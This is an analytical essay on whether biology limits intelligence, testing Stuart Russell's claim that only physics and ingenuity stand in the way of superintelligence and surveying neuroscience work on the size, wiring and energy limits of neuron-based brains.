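# Is intelligence limited by biology, and are physics and engineering the only obstacles to superintelligence?

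## What does Russell claim, and what would a biological limit on intelligence be?

Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author, with Peter Norvig, of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence (AI). Since at least 2014 he has argued that people can build machines far more capable than themselves, and that only the laws of physics and human ingenuity limit the attempt. The idea that machines might overtake people is older than the field of AI. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) recalls Alan Turing telling an audience in Manchester in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers". People who doubt that superhuman machines are possible usually suppose that something about brains, or about thinking itself, limits what any machine could do, and Russell replies that nobody has found such a limit.

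Russell's shortest statement of this is a line on a slide in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*: "Limited only by ingenuity and physics". It appears beneath "We believe we can succeed", under the heading "Why are we doing AI?" The slides are undated, but the programme in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the talk for the morning of 3 January 2015, in San Juan. Russell used the same title for a public lecture in Cambridge, England, which Krakovna (2015) reported on in June 2015 in *Stuart Russell on the long-term future of AI*.

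Russell had already made the physics part of this claim in 2014, in *Stephen Hawking*, an article in The Independent that he signed with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that no physical law stops particles from forming arrangements that compute better than those in human brains. In October 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell asked what evidence there could be "that no physically possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain". He asked this again in 2022, in nearly the same words, right after writing that there are "no fundamental obstacles" to further advances in AI.

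Neither these articles nor the opening chapter of Russell's book *Human Compatible* states that biology sets no limit on intelligence. The closest statement is in an interview, *Defining Intelligence*, where Russell (2017) said of AI research, "There's no assumption that humans are the pinnacle", and added that no one assumes nature found the best way to configure a human brain. Russell was describing what researchers need not assume, not reporting a finding. The premise that nothing known about living brains limits intelligence as such is therefore a reconstruction. It seems a fair one, because if living tissue did limit thinking machines, the slide's list of ingenuity and physics would be incomplete.

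### Intelligence and superintelligence

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell defines people and machines as intelligent to the extent that the actions they choose can be expected to achieve their objectives. His smallest example is *E. coli*, a gut bacterium. It swims longer and tumbles less when the glucose around it grows denser, and does the reverse when the glucose thins out. It has a little intelligence because its actions depend on what it perceives and tend to get it more glucose. It has only a little because it never learns. If there were poison at the top of every glucose gradient, the bacterium would swim to it every time.

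The definition does not depend on what the agent is made of. A critic who believes that only living things think may object that this assumes too much, since a machine merely behaves as if it thought. Russell can concede the word "think". He writes in *Human Compatible* that no behaviour requires consciousness, and a program that will carry out a plan to destroy humanity will do so whether or not running it also produces conscious experience. The critic then has to defend the stronger claim that nothing lifeless could *act* successfully across the range of situations that people handle.

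Nothing finite can succeed perfectly. Nobody can compute the best move in every chess position, even though a chessboard is a tiny and fully visible piece of the world. In technical work in the late 1980s and early 1990s, Russell addressed this problem with an idea he calls bounded optimality. A machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite number of programs, and the goal is to find the one, or the small group of equivalent ones, that does best in a given class of environments. Every finite machine, including the brain, therefore has a ceiling that depends on its hardware, and a different machine has a different ceiling. Russell notes that some researchers now interpret well-known human errors of reasoning as the mistakes that a very good program would make on human hardware.

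Superintelligence means a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every area of thought that matters. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good used a slightly stricter standard. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in 33rd Square's *The Long-Term Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2015).

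Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, thinks that such definitions describe nothing. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. Russell replies that a machine could exceed people on every dimension that matters, and then even Kelly would have to call it smarter. He also argues that Kelly's reasoning would make "smarter than a chimpanzee" meaningless, because chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits. Russell does agree that intelligence has many dimensions. A search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, he wrote in 2022, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember, so no single scale fits machines and there will be no single day on which AI passes human intelligence.

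### What "limited by biology" could mean

The phrase can mean a neuron ceiling, the most that a brain built of neurons on the mammalian plan could do, however evolution or medicine changed it. *Human Compatible* notes that nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres per second and that a neuron takes a few milliseconds to change state, which is quick for a biological process but slow for a circuit. The height of the ceiling depends on signal speed, energy and space inside the skull, and a machine doesn't face those constraints in the same form. A low neuron ceiling would even help Russell's case, because it would explain why human intelligence stops where it does without assuming a limit on intelligence in general.

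A biological limit can also mean the point at which natural selection stops improving intelligence. In an evolutionary trade-off, a gain in one trait makes the organism worse off in another way, so selection settles short of what is physically possible. Selection favours whatever spreads genes, so it doesn't favour logical reasoning, wit or imagination for their own sake. Russell points out that these may or may not be essential to an agent that acts well. If human brains stopped improving because a better one would have needed too much food or too long a childhood, the limit came from the resources available to an ape, which differ from those available to an engineer with a power station.

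A biological limit can also mean that thinking needs living tissue. On this view, something in cells does what no lifeless substrate can do (the substrate is the material that carries out a computation, such as nerve cells or silicon). This is the only one of these limits that would make it impossible for a machine to think, however well its silicon was engineered.

Russell's side of that dispute appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), a recorded conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker said the radical idea behind AI is that an intelligent agent consists only of rules or algorithms, with no ghost behind the mechanism. The interviewer, Lucas Perry, compared the ghost to the *élan vital*, the special force that people once thought they needed to explain life. Biologists could drop the vital force because chemistry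 had explained what it was supposed to explain. Nobody has yet done as much for thought, so the comparison is suggestive but weaker than it sounds. Russell writes in *Human Compatible* that how neurons carry out learning, reasoning and planning is "still mostly anyone's guess".

Another possibility is that a limit near the human level applies to every arrangement of matter, living or not. Such a limit is easy to mistake for a biological one, but it would be a fact of physics or mathematics, even if people first encountered it in brains. Russell's question about atoms concerns a limit of this sort.

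### The argument in steps

Russell does not set his reasoning out as a proof. Put in order, it goes something like this:

1. Intelligence is the ability to choose actions that can be expected to achieve one's objectives.
2. Brains have this ability because of how their matter is arranged, and some arrangements of lifeless matter can have it too.
3. Nothing known about living brains, or about physics, sets a limit on this ability at or near the human level.
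4. So there is no such limit, and some physically possible machine far outperforms the human brain.
5. What physics permits, people can build if they are ingenious enough.
6. So only physics and ingenuity stand between people and superintelligence.

The words "at or near the human level" matter because intelligence very likely has a maximum, but that maximum could be very far above anything a person can do. Russell says he has heard people at conferences argue that worries about superintelligence are overblown because intelligence is a physical quantity and no physical quantity can be infinite. He thinks this argument hardly merits refutation.

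Many people reject the claim that nonliving matter can support intelligence, but they are disputing facts about cells and computation. The argument's logic is weak in the step from "nobody knows of a limit" to "there is no limit", and in the claim that physics and engineering are the "only" obstacles.

### Does finding no limit show that there is none?

Russell first put his question about atoms to a panel of his own colleagues. AI100, a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University set up by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, issues a report every few years. One of these, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, says there is "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". Russell took this to be the first time that serious AI researchers had publicly called human-level or superhuman AI impossible. He wrote that it was as if leading cancer biologists had announced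 that they had always known there would never be a cure. He noted that the report contains no argument or evidence for the claim, which he attributed to tribalism, a reflex to defend AI against perceived attack. In the 2017 interview he said that if this was the AI community's official position, its members should all resign.

Russell is right that such a strong claim needs an argument, but he somewhat overstates the claim he is criticizing. The sentence he quotes is about a race of superhuman robots, not human-level AI, and it includes the word "probably".

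The question about atoms works well as a retort to the panel, but it is awkward as a premise. A failed search for evidence is informative only if the search had a decent chance of succeeding. If no evidence could ever show that every possible arrangement of atoms falls short of the brain, then we should expect to find none whether or not there is a limit, and its absence favours neither side.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks, that a limit near the human level binds all machines. Let *d* be the probability that such a limit, if it were real, would have shown itself by now. If there is no limit, the search is certain to find none. After an empty search, the probability that a limit exists is then

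*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

Suppose we initially think there is a 50% chance that a limit exists, and let *d* be the probability that a search would find a real limit. If *d* is 20%, an empty search lowers our estimate only to 0.40/0.90, or 44%. If *d* is 90%, it lowers our estimate to 0.05/0.55, or 9%. If *d* is zero, which is what Russell's question implies when taken literally, our estimate stays at 50% however long we search.

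So the inference from "no evidence" to "no limit" is stronger when *d* is higher, and *d* depends on the kind of limit. If the limit were a law of nature, *d* would probably be large, because such a law would be hard to miss. Physicists have found general prohibitions before, and this one would have to prevent any object from out-thinking a human brain while leaving ordinary computers unaffected. The 2014 article's appeal to physics is therefore a good reason to doubt that a limit of this kind exists.

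A limit that came from the difficulty of design alone would be much harder to detect. Each step beyond the human level might be harder to find than the last, for any designer using any material. No one would notice until they had built general systems close to that level and seen them stall, and in 2019 nobody had such a system.

AlphaGo, a Go program, beat the former champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and the reigning champion Ke Jie in 2017. Some experts had not expected this before 2097, if ever. If the best human players had been near the limit of what any physical system can do, the program should have levelled off at about their strength. Instead, people learned new things about the game from it, as Russell told the physicist Sean Carroll in *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* (2020). This is decent evidence about board games, but Go has fixed rules and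 an agreed way of winning. Russell himself contrasts it with driving to the airport, where the driver does not know what the other cars will do or exactly what the passenger wants.

The starting figure also needs an argument, and 50% looks high. Russell describes intelligence as a continuum from something like a thermostat up to humans "and even beyond". A limit on all matter could fall anywhere above the human level, so it would be a strange coincidence, in need of explanation, if it fell right where one species of primate happens to be. Someone who starts at 10% ends at about 8% if *d* is 20%, and at about 1% if *d* is 90%. But a reader who thinks evolution has been pushing brains against a universal limit for hundreds of millions of years will start well above 50%. For that reader, the details of neurons are important evidence, because if brains stop where they do for reasons peculiar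 to neurons, no universal limit is needed to explain it.

### Rutherford, Szilard and perpetual motion

Russell's story about experts who say "impossible" appears in the 2015 slides, in the 2017 interview and, at greatest length, in *Human Compatible*. The title of *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) also comes from it.

Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most distinguished nuclear physicist of his day, knew that atomic nuclei store immense energy. But on 11 September 1933 he told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech in *The Times*, went for a walk, and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A nucleus repels protons, since both carry positive charge, but it does not repel neutrons, so a neutron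 can enter it, release energy, and free more neutrons to do the same. By Russell's count, sixteen hours separated Rutherford's "never" from Szilard's invention. Szilard filed a secret patent for a reactor the following year. Russell concludes that "betting against human ingenuity is foolhardy", particularly when the future of the species is at stake.

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke drew a general rule from cases like this. A distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) opens its discussion of Russell's book by applying this rule to Russell, who says that superintelligence is possible, though the reviewer admits to being half joking.

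Half joking is about the right way to make this argument. Ingenious inventors spent centuries trying to build machines that would run forever without fuel, and the people who bet against them won every time because energy is conserved. Stories about experts who wrongly said "never" are also a biased sample, since people rarely retell the cases where the expert was right. In a 2013 talk in London, Russell named five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity. One was faster-than-light travel, which is probably impossible, and he acknowledged that superintelligent AI would bring it about only if it was possible.

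A law of physics rules out perpetual motion, but Rutherford had no such law against atomic power. He knew the energy was there and, given the physics of 1933, could see no way to reach it. The AI100 panel named no law against superintelligence either, so on present knowledge superintelligence has more in common with atomic power before Szilard's walk than with a perpetual motion machine. The story supports Russell to that extent, but it doesn't show that superintelligence can be built, because Szilard's success is evidence only about nuclei.

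Russell himself draws only a partial parallel. He said in 2017 that AI could not go from "never" to solved overnight, because it needs more than one breakthrough, and even Szilard's idea took another five or six years to reach a working demonstration.

### The word "only"

On the slide, "Limited only by ingenuity and physics" appears beneath "We believe we can succeed". The claim is about what people *can* do, and Russell says in *Human Compatible* that he does not hold that success in AI will necessarily happen. Wars, recessions or laws might get in the way, but this does not refute the claim, because delaying something does not make it impossible. However, Russell also names obstacles in his own writings that do not fit well under either ingenuity or physics.

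When Carroll interviewed him, Russell said that the biggest obstacle for AI is computational intractability. For many problems, an algorithm guaranteed to find the best possible answer would have to run until the universe ends, and a problem twice the size would take a billion times longer. This limit is mathematical, so neither better engineering nor different laws of physics would remove it. But it limits people at least as much as machines, which is why Russell goes on to ask how much closer to perfect rationality a machine could get than a human being. Intractability rules out a perfect agent, but it does not necessarily rule out one that is far better than people.

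It is harder to tell whether Russell counts money, materials and politics as obstacles. In his 2022 essay he warns against underestimating "political and economic difficulties", but he mostly means those that would follow success, when companies or countries may hoard the technology, and land and raw materials become relatively expensive. He thinks the incentives to build the technology are so large that the momentum "appears unstoppable".

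Russell's 2015 slides contain a counterexample to that. He answers the claim that nobody can control research by citing the 1975 Asilomar workshop, where biologists restricted their own experiments on recombinant DNA, and the American ban on modifying the human germline, the genes that parents pass to their children. In 2017 he praised those biologists for deciding that they could alter the human genome but would not. Physics allowed it and scientists were learning how to do it, but for decades a decision not to do it stood in the way.

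"Ingenuity" is also a vague word. If every failure counts as a lack of ingenuity, the claim can never be false and is not very informative. If the word means the cleverness of human designers, biology could still be a limit, because designers think with neurons and people might not be intelligent enough to design anything more intelligent than themselves. Russell has never made the design problem sound easy. In 2022 he endorsed a 1977 remark by the AI pioneer John McCarthy that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take between five and 500 years.

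There is some reason to doubt that a machine's abilities are limited by its designer's. In the late 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a program that learned checkers by playing against itself, and it became better at the game than he was. Samuel had to devise a way for it to learn, but he didn't have to know how to play that well himself. In 1965 Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, since that is an intellectual activity too. From then on, the ingenuity in Russell's formula would not have to be human.

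## What limits a brain made of neurons?

A neuron collects signals through short branches called dendrites and sends out a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, along a fibre called an axon. The axon ends at synapses, junctions where a chemical usually carries the signal to the next cell. Adding neurons or making them signal faster could make a brain more capable, but both run into physical problems fairly soon. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 survey by the journalist Douglas Fox, focuses on the problems that come from neurons themselves and sets aside anatomical obstacles such as the width of the birth canal, which evolution might get round.

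### Faster fibres take up more room

A spike moves along an axon because current from the active stretch spreads forward and sets off the stretch ahead. The further the current gets before it leaks out, the faster the spike travels. In *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* (1995), Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick start from the standard formula for that distance,

λ = √(*r*ₘ / *r*ᵢ),

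where *r*ₘ is the resistance of the axon's membrane and *r*ᵢ is the resistance along its inside. In an axon of radius *R*, the first falls as 1/*R* and the second as 1/*R*², so λ grows only as the square root of *R*. A bare axon that is twice as wide carries current 1.4 times as far and fills four times the space. It also uses about twice the energy, according to Scientific American, for a gain in speed of roughly 40%. Squid have taken this route to its extreme, with axons up to a millimetre wide that conduct at 20 metres per second.

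Mammals rely on myelin, a fatty insulation with gaps at regular intervals, which makes the spike hop from gap to gap. Cochrane and colleagues estimate that this makes the spike travel about ten times faster than in an uninsulated axon of the same width. But once an axon is insulated, doubling its speed again requires doubling its width, which quadruples its volume.

The extra volume cancels much of the gain in speed because signals have further to travel. Suppose every axon became twice as fast and the brain grew to four times its volume to hold them. Its radius would grow by a factor of about 1.6, the cube root of four, so a signal would cross it only about 1.26 times as fast as before. Cochrane and colleagues count this as a 25% improvement in intelligence.

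Thicker axons and dendrites carry signals faster, but they also push cells farther apart, so signals have farther to travel. Evolution seems to have balanced these effects well at short range. Axons and dendrites make up about 60% of the brain's grey matter, the tissue that holds cell bodies, synapses and local connections. Laughlin and Sejnowski's *Communication in Neuronal Networks* (2003) cites a calculation that this is roughly the share that minimises local delays.

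### White matter grows faster than grey

White matter, the tissue made of long-distance axons, is harder to keep small. Across 59 mammal species, its volume grows as the volume of grey matter raised to the power 1.23, so a brain with ten times as much grey matter has about seventeen times as much white matter.

Laughlin and Sejnowski explain most of this exponent by geometry. Suppose each patch of cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, needs a fixed number of long fibres to connect it to the rest. The number of fibres then grows roughly in proportion to the volume of grey matter, *G*. Their average length grows with the width of the brain, as *G*^(1/3). If their thickness stays the same, their total volume grows as number times length, or *G*^(4/3). The cortex also gets slightly thicker in larger brains, as *G*^0.10, which means less surface per unit of volume and therefore fewer fibres.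 Subtracting 0.10 from 1.33 gives the observed 1.23.

As brains get larger, white matter grows faster than grey matter, which Werbos and Wack (2026), in *Beyond scaling*, call a "geometric cost trap". White matter has less than 7% of the volume of grey matter in the smallest insect-eating mammals and nearly 80% in whales and elephants. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, a brain-imaging comparison of 14 primate species, found the same pattern in brains ranging from a galago's to a human's.

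Larger brains cope partly by giving up connections. Two human cortical neurons in the same millimetre-wide column of tissue have about a one in a hundred chance of being directly linked, compared with one in a million for distant neurons. Larger brains also split into more specialised areas, and their two hemispheres take on different jobs. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that this specialisation, which biologists long took as a mark of intelligence, may just be a workaround that large brains need to stay connected.

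A large brain could keep its delays short by thickening its long axons in proportion to their length, but this would make the brain even larger. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter*, an electron-microscope study of three human brains and a macaque's, describes a compromise in which most axons are about as thin in large brains as in small ones, but large brains add a small number of very thick fibres. The widest in the study measured 9 thousandths of a millimetre in the human tissue and 6.5 in the monkey's. A few signals therefore cross a large brain quickly while the rest take longer. *How axon and dendrite branching are guided* suggests that these delays may be another reason why large brains keep related skills and memories in local clusters.

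### The thinnest fibres fire by accident

If thick axons need so much space and energy, a brain might do better by making everything smaller. Thinner axons would let cells pack closer together, and the shorter distances would make up for some of the lost speed. But ion channels limit how far axons can shrink. These protein pores open to let charged atoms through the cell's membrane. Spikes depend on them, and heat alone can open or shut one.

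Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, compares an ion channel to a valve on a spring. A valve with a loose spring takes little energy to switch but flips at random, while one with a stiff spring is more reliable but takes more energy. Neurons use channels that behave like valves with loose springs, and they get reliable signals by averaging the random openings of many channels. The ratio of signal to noise rises only with the square root of the number of channels, so making a neuron twice as precise takes four times as many channels and about four times the energy. A very thin axon has few channels to average over, and a single channel opening at random can set off a false spike.

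Such thin axons are too small for most instruments to record from, so little is known directly about how well they work. Faisal and Laughlin (2007), in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, simulated them channel by channel. They sent the same input down the same model axon 60 times, so any difference between runs came from the random behaviour of channels. In an axon 0.2 micrometres wide (a micrometre is a thousandth of a millimetre), false spikes appeared about once a second. Real spikes almost never failed, but their timing varied by about 0.4 milliseconds where they began and 0.6 milliseconds two millimetres further on. Over that distance, the information in each spike fell from about 3.5 bits to 2.6. Axons wider than 0.5 micrometres were reliable.

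An axon thinner than about 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres produces false spikes so often that it is useless for communication. Faisal, Laughlin and John White worked out this limit in 2005. *Axon size matters*, a short notice of that work, explains that the limit is abrupt because the rate of false spikes rises exponentially as the axon narrows. Laughlin gave Scientific American a looser figure of 0.15 to 0.2 micrometres. The local axons of the cortex average about 0.3 micrometres, so by either figure evolution could not make them much thinner.

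Faisal and Laughlin varied the main properties of the membrane and its channels by up to 50% in either direction, and used channels from both squid and rodents. Either the same kinds of noise appeared or the axon stopped working. The limit on axon width is therefore probably the firmest limit on neurons, though it applies only to fibres that signal by opening protein pores. Cell bodies face a similar limit on size. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* modelled neuronal compartments less than 5 micrometres across and found more than ten false spikes a second, with too little room inside for the mitochondria needed to power them.

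### Most of the energy goes on communication

The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy at rest. In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), Attwell and Laughlin estimated how rodents' grey matter uses energy. Every signal lets ions cross a cell's membrane, and the cell uses energy to pump them back, so they could estimate the energy from the number of ions. Spikes used 47% of the total, and the effects of the chemical messenger glutamate on receiving cells used 34%. Keeping neurons ready to fire used 13%, and recycling glutamate used 3%.

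The brain's energy supply limits how often neurons can fire. Laughlin and Sejnowski report that it allows about five spikes per neuron per second in a rat's cortex and fewer than one in a human's. The long-distance axons in the human cortex could together carry about a terabit (a million million bits) per second if they all ran at full rate, but the brain could never supply enough energy for that. It saves energy by keeping most neurons quiet. Estimates of the most energy-efficient share of neurons to keep active at once range from 1% to 16%. A brain with more neurons would therefore need more food, or each neuron would have to fire less often.

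Later work has substantially revised estimates of where the brain's energy goes. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (Karbowski, 2014) concludes that synapses use more energy than spikes, and that early energy budgets underestimated how often synapses release neurotransmitter. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a 2025 review, adds that a spike lets in only about 25% more sodium than the theoretical minimum, so spikes use less energy than the classic budgets estimated, while recycling the packets that hold neurotransmitter may use more. In *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016) point out that only about half of the whole brain's energy goes directly to processing information. In slices of young rat brain, they traced much of the rest to cells rebuilding their internal skeletons and making fats.

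Whether the brain uses most of its energy for communication depends on whether synapses count as communication or computation. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020) separates the energy a neuron uses to combine its inputs from the energy it uses to send the result elsewhere. The paper's first estimate was about 0.2 watts for computation in the whole cortex and more than twenty times as much for long-distance communication. The exact ratio depends on its definition of computation, which other researchers need not accept. But if the ratio is even roughly right, most of the cortex's signalling energy goes to moving results around, and a brain whose wiring used less energy could do far more thinking on the same food.

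### Heat and blood

Nearly all of the energy a brain uses ends up as heat. Blood carries the heat away, since conduction through the skull is far too slow, but blood vessels take up room. Cochrane and colleagues worked out how much room they would take in a larger brain by imagining eight small brains joined into one of twice the radius. Each small brain keeps its own vessels, and the combined brain needs an additional artery and vein to reach the middle.

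If blood cannot flow any faster, the cross-section of the main vessels must grow in proportion to the volume of tissue they supply, and so as the cube of the brain's radius. The vessels also lengthen in proportion to the radius, so their volume grows as its fourth power. The brain's volume grows only as the cube, so the share taken up by blood doubles whenever the radius doubles. Cochrane and colleagues take that share to be one fourteenth in the human brain. After three doublings, blood would fill eight fourteenths of the skull, and the brain would have about 250 times as much working tissue as a human one.

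So heat does set a limit, but a distant one. They assumed that the brain gives off 50 watts, well above the usual estimates of 15 to 20, so if anything they overstated the difficulty of cooling it. The heart isn't an obstacle either. Drag on the blood is greatest in the smallest vessels, and each wider level of branching adds less, so by their calculation the pressure needed never exceeds about 7 kilopascals, however large the brain. A human heart already produces about 13.

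### Three imaginary brains

Cochrane and colleagues first treat speed, space and connectivity separately, then combine them in a single model. They define an intelligent system as one that compares its present situation with memories of past ones, and they treat each synapse as a memory. By this definition, a brain is more intelligent if it can compare more memories in a given time. Intelligence in this model therefore depends on how quickly a signal can reach all the synapses.

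Let *M* be the number of synapses and *I* the number of connections each unit has. After one step a signal has reached *I* places, after two steps *I*², and after *P* steps *I*^*P*. To reach everything, *I*^*P* has to equal *M*, which gives

*P* = log *M* / log *I*.

With more connections, a signal needs fewer steps to cross the brain, and each step takes about 2 milliseconds because a chemical has to cross a synapse. Electrical junctions between cells are much faster, but learning takes place at the chemical ones, and Cochrane and colleagues estimate that relying on them slows the brain about tenfold. More connections also require more fibres (*I* × *M* / 2 in total), which make the brain larger, so signals have farther to travel. The model compares the time saved by fewer steps with the time added by longer distances, using 10¹⁵ synapses and a signal speed of 10 metres per second.

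| Brain | Connections per unit | Steps | Diameter | Time at synapses | Time in transit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10,000 | 4 | 10 cm | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Two connections per unit | 2 | 50 | 1.25 cm | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| Fully connected | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 100 m | 2 ms | 10,000 ms |

The normal brain responds in about 20 milliseconds. The sparse brain would fit inside a grape but takes five times as long to respond, with nearly all of that time spent at synapses. The fully connected brain is as long as a football pitch and takes ten seconds to respond.

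The diameters in these examples don't quite follow from the paper's model, in which volume grows with the number of fibres. Under that model, if a normal brain is 10 centimetres wide, a sparse brain would be about 0.6 centimetres wide and a fully connected one about 460 metres wide. Both extremes would still be slower than the normal brain, so the main point still holds.

Cochrane and colleagues conclude that 10,000 connections per unit is the ideal number for these materials, because synapses and transit then take equal time. But their formulas give the lowest total time nearer 1,000 connections. The total is about 17 milliseconds with 100 connections, 15 with 1,000, 17.5 with 10,000 and 27.5 with 100,000. Having ten times more or fewer connections than 1,000 therefore adds only 2 to 2.5 milliseconds, and Cochrane and colleagues call this flat part of their graph a plateau. Rewiring a human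 brain would thus gain very little speed. The brain's actual wiring is also weak evidence that evolution tuned it to this optimum, since a wide range of wirings would have done about as well.

Enlarging the brain to make room for faster axons gains little either. Quadrupling its size gives a 25% improvement, but only about 15% after accounting for the extra blood vessels, and at eight times the size there is a 12% loss.

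The paper gives two estimates of how close the human brain is to its limit. Its conclusion states that the brain is within 10 to 20% of its absolute maximum, while its graph of processing power puts the brain 20 to 30% below an optimum at about twice the present volume. These estimates differ noticeably, because a brain 30% below the optimum could improve by 43% before reaching it, and a brain 10% below could improve by only 11%. The lower figure may allow for the harm that doubling the brain's volume would do, since the conclusion refers to a maximum "before we suffer anatomical and/or mental deficiencies" and the paper raises concerns about how a heavy brain would withstand a blow. But the paper never calculates that effect. It also repeats the myth that people use less than a tenth of their mental capacity, which seems inconsistent with a brain near its limit.

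Their more cautious claim holds up better. They argue that genetic engineering could not make the brain ten times better at processing information, because it would have to improve axons, synapses, spike duration and heat removal all at once. Improving only one would leave the others as bottlenecks. They write that drugs and genes could help people reach the limit set by neurons, but not raise it much.

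### The largest useful primate brain

*Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) also finds a ceiling, but without modeling signals. Hofman, of the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience, measured how the parts of the brain grow across monkeys, apes and humans, and extended the curves to hypothetical primates.

In these species, grey matter grows almost in proportion to the whole brain (as brain volume to the power 0.985), while white matter grows faster (to the power 1.241). White matter makes up 9% of the brain in a pygmy marmoset and about 35% in a human. If the trend held, it would make up about half in a primate with a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, compared with about 1,400 for a human. The volume not taken up by the cortex and its wiring has to hold the rest of the brain, including the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, and the brain stem, which controls basic functions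 such as breathing.

At first that remainder grows along with the brain. But white matter takes up a growing share of each additional cubic centimetre, and once the brain reaches 3,575 cubic centimetres, the cortex and its fibres take up all of it. The remainder peaks there at 366 cubic centimetres, then shrinks in larger brains and reaches zero at about 8,750 cubic centimetres. A brain that size would have a cortex connected to nothing, so Hofman treats it as an absolute limit that no real brain would approach. He estimates that a primate brain has its greatest processing power at the peak, roughly 3,500 cubic centimetres, and that modern humans are at about two-thirds of that maximum.

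The best size and the absolute end are really one result. If grey matter is simply proportional to brain volume *V*, which is nearly what Hofman measured, the remainder has the form

*S* = *cV* − *bV*^1.24,

where *c* is the share of the brain that grey matter leaves free and *b* sets the amount of white matter. This is zero when *V* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/0.24). A little calculus shows that it always peaks at 41% of that volume, and 41% of 8,750 is about 3,590. The formula also shows how fragile both numbers are. Because 1/0.24 is more than four, an error of 10% in the ratio of *c* to *b* moves both sizes by almost half. And the end point lies at about six times the volume of an average human brain, far outside the range of species that Hofman measured.

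The step from anatomy to intelligence is even weaker. Hofman argues that once the lower parts of the brain begin to shrink, the brain becomes worse at integrating its activity, even though it has more cortical neurons. That may be true, but the curves don't show it, because they describe volumes, and nobody has tested how much cerebellum or brain stem a given amount of thinking requires. A 1984 model by Prothero and Sundsten, which Hofman describes, gives his argument some support. In the model, the openings through which fibres enter the folds of the cortex eventually narrow as a brain grows and folds more tightly, and their total area is greatest at a brain volume of about 2,800 cubic centimetres.

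Hofman cites Cochrane and colleagues in support, and both models put the best brain size at between two and three times the present volume. They disagree about how much a brain would gain by growing to that size. Cochrane and colleagues find a gain so small that the growth would hardly be worth it. The gain is larger in Hofman's model, where the present brain is at two-thirds of the maximum and so could improve by half. That is hard to reconcile with his remark, near the start of the article, that human evolution has "nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence".

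### Diminishing returns instead of a wall

Laughlin, whose work supplies much of the physics here, doubts that brains face a fixed maximum like the speed of light. He told Scientific American that he thinks diminishing returns are more likely, with each further increase in resources improving a brain less than the one before. Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how neurons encode information, thinks the same about adding brain cells. Their view fits the calculations better than an absolute maximum does. Only the limit on axon width resembles a fixed maximum, and it applies to a component rather than the whole brain. A brain whose thinnest axons are as thin as they can be may still grow or rearrange its connections, but doing so would take more and more resources.

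How much larger a brain must be to hold more neurons depends on the kind of cell, and evolution has already changed this relationship at least once. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* compared rodents with primates and found that the volume of a rodent's cortex grows as the number of its neurons to the power 1.65. In primates the exponent is 0.97. A rodent with ten times the neurons therefore needs a cortex about 45 times as large, while a primate needs one about nine times as large. The difference arises because most neurons stay small in larger primate brains. A rodent with 100 billion neurons would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, by one estimate in Scientific American. A limit for mammalian brains calculated from rodents alone would therefore be far below what human brains have already reached.

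Human neurons may be another exception. MIT News reported in 2021 that researchers comparing neurons across mammals found that larger neurons have more densely packed ion channels in nearly every species. Human neurons have far fewer channels than this pattern predicts. Channels use energy because a cell has to pump back the ions they let through. Werbos and Wack suggest that the human brain uses the saved energy for long-distance wiring, and that brains have advanced by changing their architecture rather than by growing more of the same. The measurement covered ten species and is solid enough, although the human samples came from people having surgery for epilepsy. The explanation of how the brain uses the saved energy is a guess.

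Both ceilings apply to brains built on the mammalian plan. Hofman rules out only steady improvement on that plan, and writes that he can't exclude new structures or further specialisation. The plan may be hard to escape, because evolution has to work with parts that have existed for half a billion years. The developmental neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert likens this to building a battleship from modified aeroplane parts. Gerhard Roth, a neurobiologist at the University of Bremen, notes that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have brains that look nothing alike, yet the circuits they use for seeing, smelling and finding their way have the same basic arrangement. Lineages that arrived at the same design separately may have found the best that neurons can do. But all these brains are made of neurons, so we can't infer from their similarities what other materials could do.

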